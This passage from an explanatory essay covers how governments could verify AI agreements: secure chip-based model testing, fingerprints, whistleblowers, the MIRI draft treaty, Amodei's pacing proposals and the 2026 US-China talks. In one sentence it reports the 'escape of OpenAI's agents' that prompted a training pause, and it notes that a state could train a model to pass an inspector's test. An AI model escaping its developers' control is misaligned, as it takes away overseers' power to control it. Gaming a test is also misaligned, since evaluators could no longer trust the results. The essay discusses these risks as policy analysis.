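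Cheating would require adding cables or altering the network equipment, which an inspector could see. But the restriction would fail if developers found ways to train with much less communication between chips. Developers now also improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and learn from the results. Slow-linked chips could produce the attempts, and another site could do the learning.

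### Testing a model without taking it

Suppose Washington wants to test a Chinese model for a forbidden ability. Beijing won't hand over the model because Washington could copy it, and Washington won't hand over its test because Beijing could train the model to pass. A secure area on a chip, called a trusted execution environment, could run the test on the model without letting either side read the other's material. Each government would approve the program in advance, and the chip would release only the agreed result.

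The inspectors also have to know they are testing the right model. They could take a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers or soldiers use. If the two differed, Beijing would have to explain why. This check would still miss a second model that Beijing never declared. Scher and Thiergart also warn that current chips may not withstand an attack by a government that owns the building where the chips are kept. The processors that Petrie and colleagues proposed for enforcing rules on chips might provide stronger protection.

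Workers may expose a secret training run that monitoring equipment misses. Such a run needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom could tell a foreign inspector about it. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work and could cover almost any kind of rule. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would risk prison or worse, and an American one might too. Employers may also need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of the work, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help break an agreement. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 with a few years' work, but possibly very difficult for more capable ones.

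Governments can use several of these checks together, and a suspicious result from one need not lead to a crisis. Under MAIM, a government that mistook a rival's cloud computing service for a bid for dominance might bomb it. If an agreement allowed inspections, the government could ask to see inside the site first. A refusal would be a warning sign, although the rival might refuse because the site also did secret military work.

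Scher and Thiergart conclude that checking many agreements would probably be feasible even at short notice, if governments wanted an agreement enough to let inspectors in. When they wrote, most of the technical methods were years from ready. Governments that begin late would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras and interviews, which reveal the most to the other side.

### Proposals to slow down

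Scher also helped write the draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring.

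The limit on chips is essential because 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, while 16 would need about five years. The draft also addresses the problem of better algorithms by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check. Inspectors would find that ban much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, since a researcher can have an idea without any equipment. The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

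In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted Washington to help build the means of slowing down in case it became necessary. Inspectors, secure tests and records of chip use would help with that, even if no government had yet chosen a limit.

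The letter followed the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had also led Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to pause the company's training. He said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in the title is that each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but fall behind if it does so alone.

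In November, Amodei went further and proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His plan includes risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

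A waiting period avoids the need to decide exactly when AI research has become fully automated. If a company takes 120 days to build each generation of models, adding a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce its output from three generations a year to about two. An evaluator inside the company could check when the company began using a new model. But someone would still have to decide which models were strong enough to trigger the wait, and a company might release many small improvements to avoid triggering it.

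Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he had proposed coordinating with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. The controls are meant to preserve a lead large enough for American companies to slow down safely. If Chinese developers didn't slow down too, two or three of Amodei's waits would use up the six-month lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025.

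Beijing would not see this as a mutual cap, because Washington would be slowing itself while trying to slow China more. But it could still help produce one, because an American government with evaluators inside every leading company could show a foreign inspector much more than it can now, and would be better able to keep a promise about what those companies did.

### The charge of regulatory capture

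Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. A leading company may welcome expensive safety rules because it can afford to follow them and a new competitor can't. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

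Other critics want regulation but don't trust AI companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but argued against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

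A plan can serve a company's interests and still reduce a danger. Amodei's proposed legislation partly answers Karpf, because it would give the government powers that companies couldn't waive. The critics are right to look closely at who sets the thresholds and who pays the evaluators. A rule that applied only above a very large amount of computation would spare most small companies, but Anthropic's competitors would have good reason to object if its staff wrote the tests.

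China could raise a similar objection to an international cap. Freezing both countries at their current level would favour whichever was ahead, just as safety rules may favour the leading company. Equal limits on computation would favour the country with better algorithms, while equal limits on tested abilities would favour the one with more chips to run its systems. A cap that took effect only after the weaker side had caught up might be easier to agree on, but the stronger side would have to accept losing its lead.

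### What the autumn talks produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. In *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), the Atlantic Council had advised readers not to rely on the two leaders to slow AI, but not to rule them out either. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs.

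The United States and China agreed to begin a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They match closely, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November.

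Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models and warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that they made no commitment to slow development. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

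In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on what Trump called "minimum guardrails" for AI, though he admitted that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

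The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a capability cap of a sort, because it limits what an AI system may do. It goes beyond Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A rival watching a missile launch can't see whether an officer approved it or software acted alone. Even when an officer is involved, having ten seconds to accept an AI system's recommendation may make that involvement nominal.

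None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet. Exchanging testing methods could still help the two governments prepare for a cap, because they can't enforce a limit on tested abilities until they agree on the tests. The incident channel could help with false alarms. If American satellites saw 50,000 chips arriving at one Chinese site, Washington could ask about them before assuming the worst. Beijing's answer would be much more useful if it could also invite someone to inspect the site.

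### Reassuring a rival that expects to fall behind

Washington might refuse a cap but still want to persuade Beijing that it needn't attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could keep developing powerful AI and credibly promise not to use it to threaten another country's survival. Their definition of restraint excludes a decision to forgo superintelligence. A cap would stop Washington from gaining overwhelming power, whereas restraint would govern what it did with that power.

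One way to make a promise credible, which political scientists call tying hands, is to ensure that breaking it would hurt whoever made it. For example, an American president who publicly vowed to respect China's sovereignty would lose face by breaking the vow. This works only if the loss outweighs the gain from cheating. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would be enough, since a country that could dominate all the others might care little about what they thought of it. American voters might also not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if doing so seemed to benefit them.

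Another problem they identify is that a government's intentions can change. Beijing might trust the current president but not the next one, or suspect that anyone would become more aggressive once domination was within reach. An aggressive government could also behave well for years while it waited to get ahead.

Patell and Guest therefore consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to carry out the threat. They discuss hardware that would prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train models to follow. Beijing would need to confirm that the training had worked and that nobody had retrained the model since, so it would again face the problems of testing a secret model.

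American promises could prevent a war more easily if Beijing were unsure of the danger. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Beijing would lose 100 if the United States came to dominate it and 30 if it started a war that was certain to prevent this. It would attack if it put the chance of domination above 30%. If it were sure that AI could give Washington the power to dominate it and that Washington would get that power, American promises would have to convince it that the chance of Washington using the power was below 30%. If it saw only a 50% chance that such power was possible and, if it was, an 80% chance that Washington would get it, the promises would only have to convince it that the chance of Washington using the power was below 75%.

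The promise might not have to last forever either, since Beijing may expect to catch up within a few years and would need reassurance only until then. Patell and Guest argue that the promise would not be an undue concession to an adversary, because it would benefit the United States by making a costly war less likely. They note that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory over the Soviet Union.

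Washington could accept a narrow cap, giving up only the abilities that Beijing fears most, such as using AI to track missile submarines, while continuing to develop AI for medicine and business. Chinese inspectors would then need to test whether American models can track submarines, and the US Navy would have to allow the tests without revealing how its own submarines hide.
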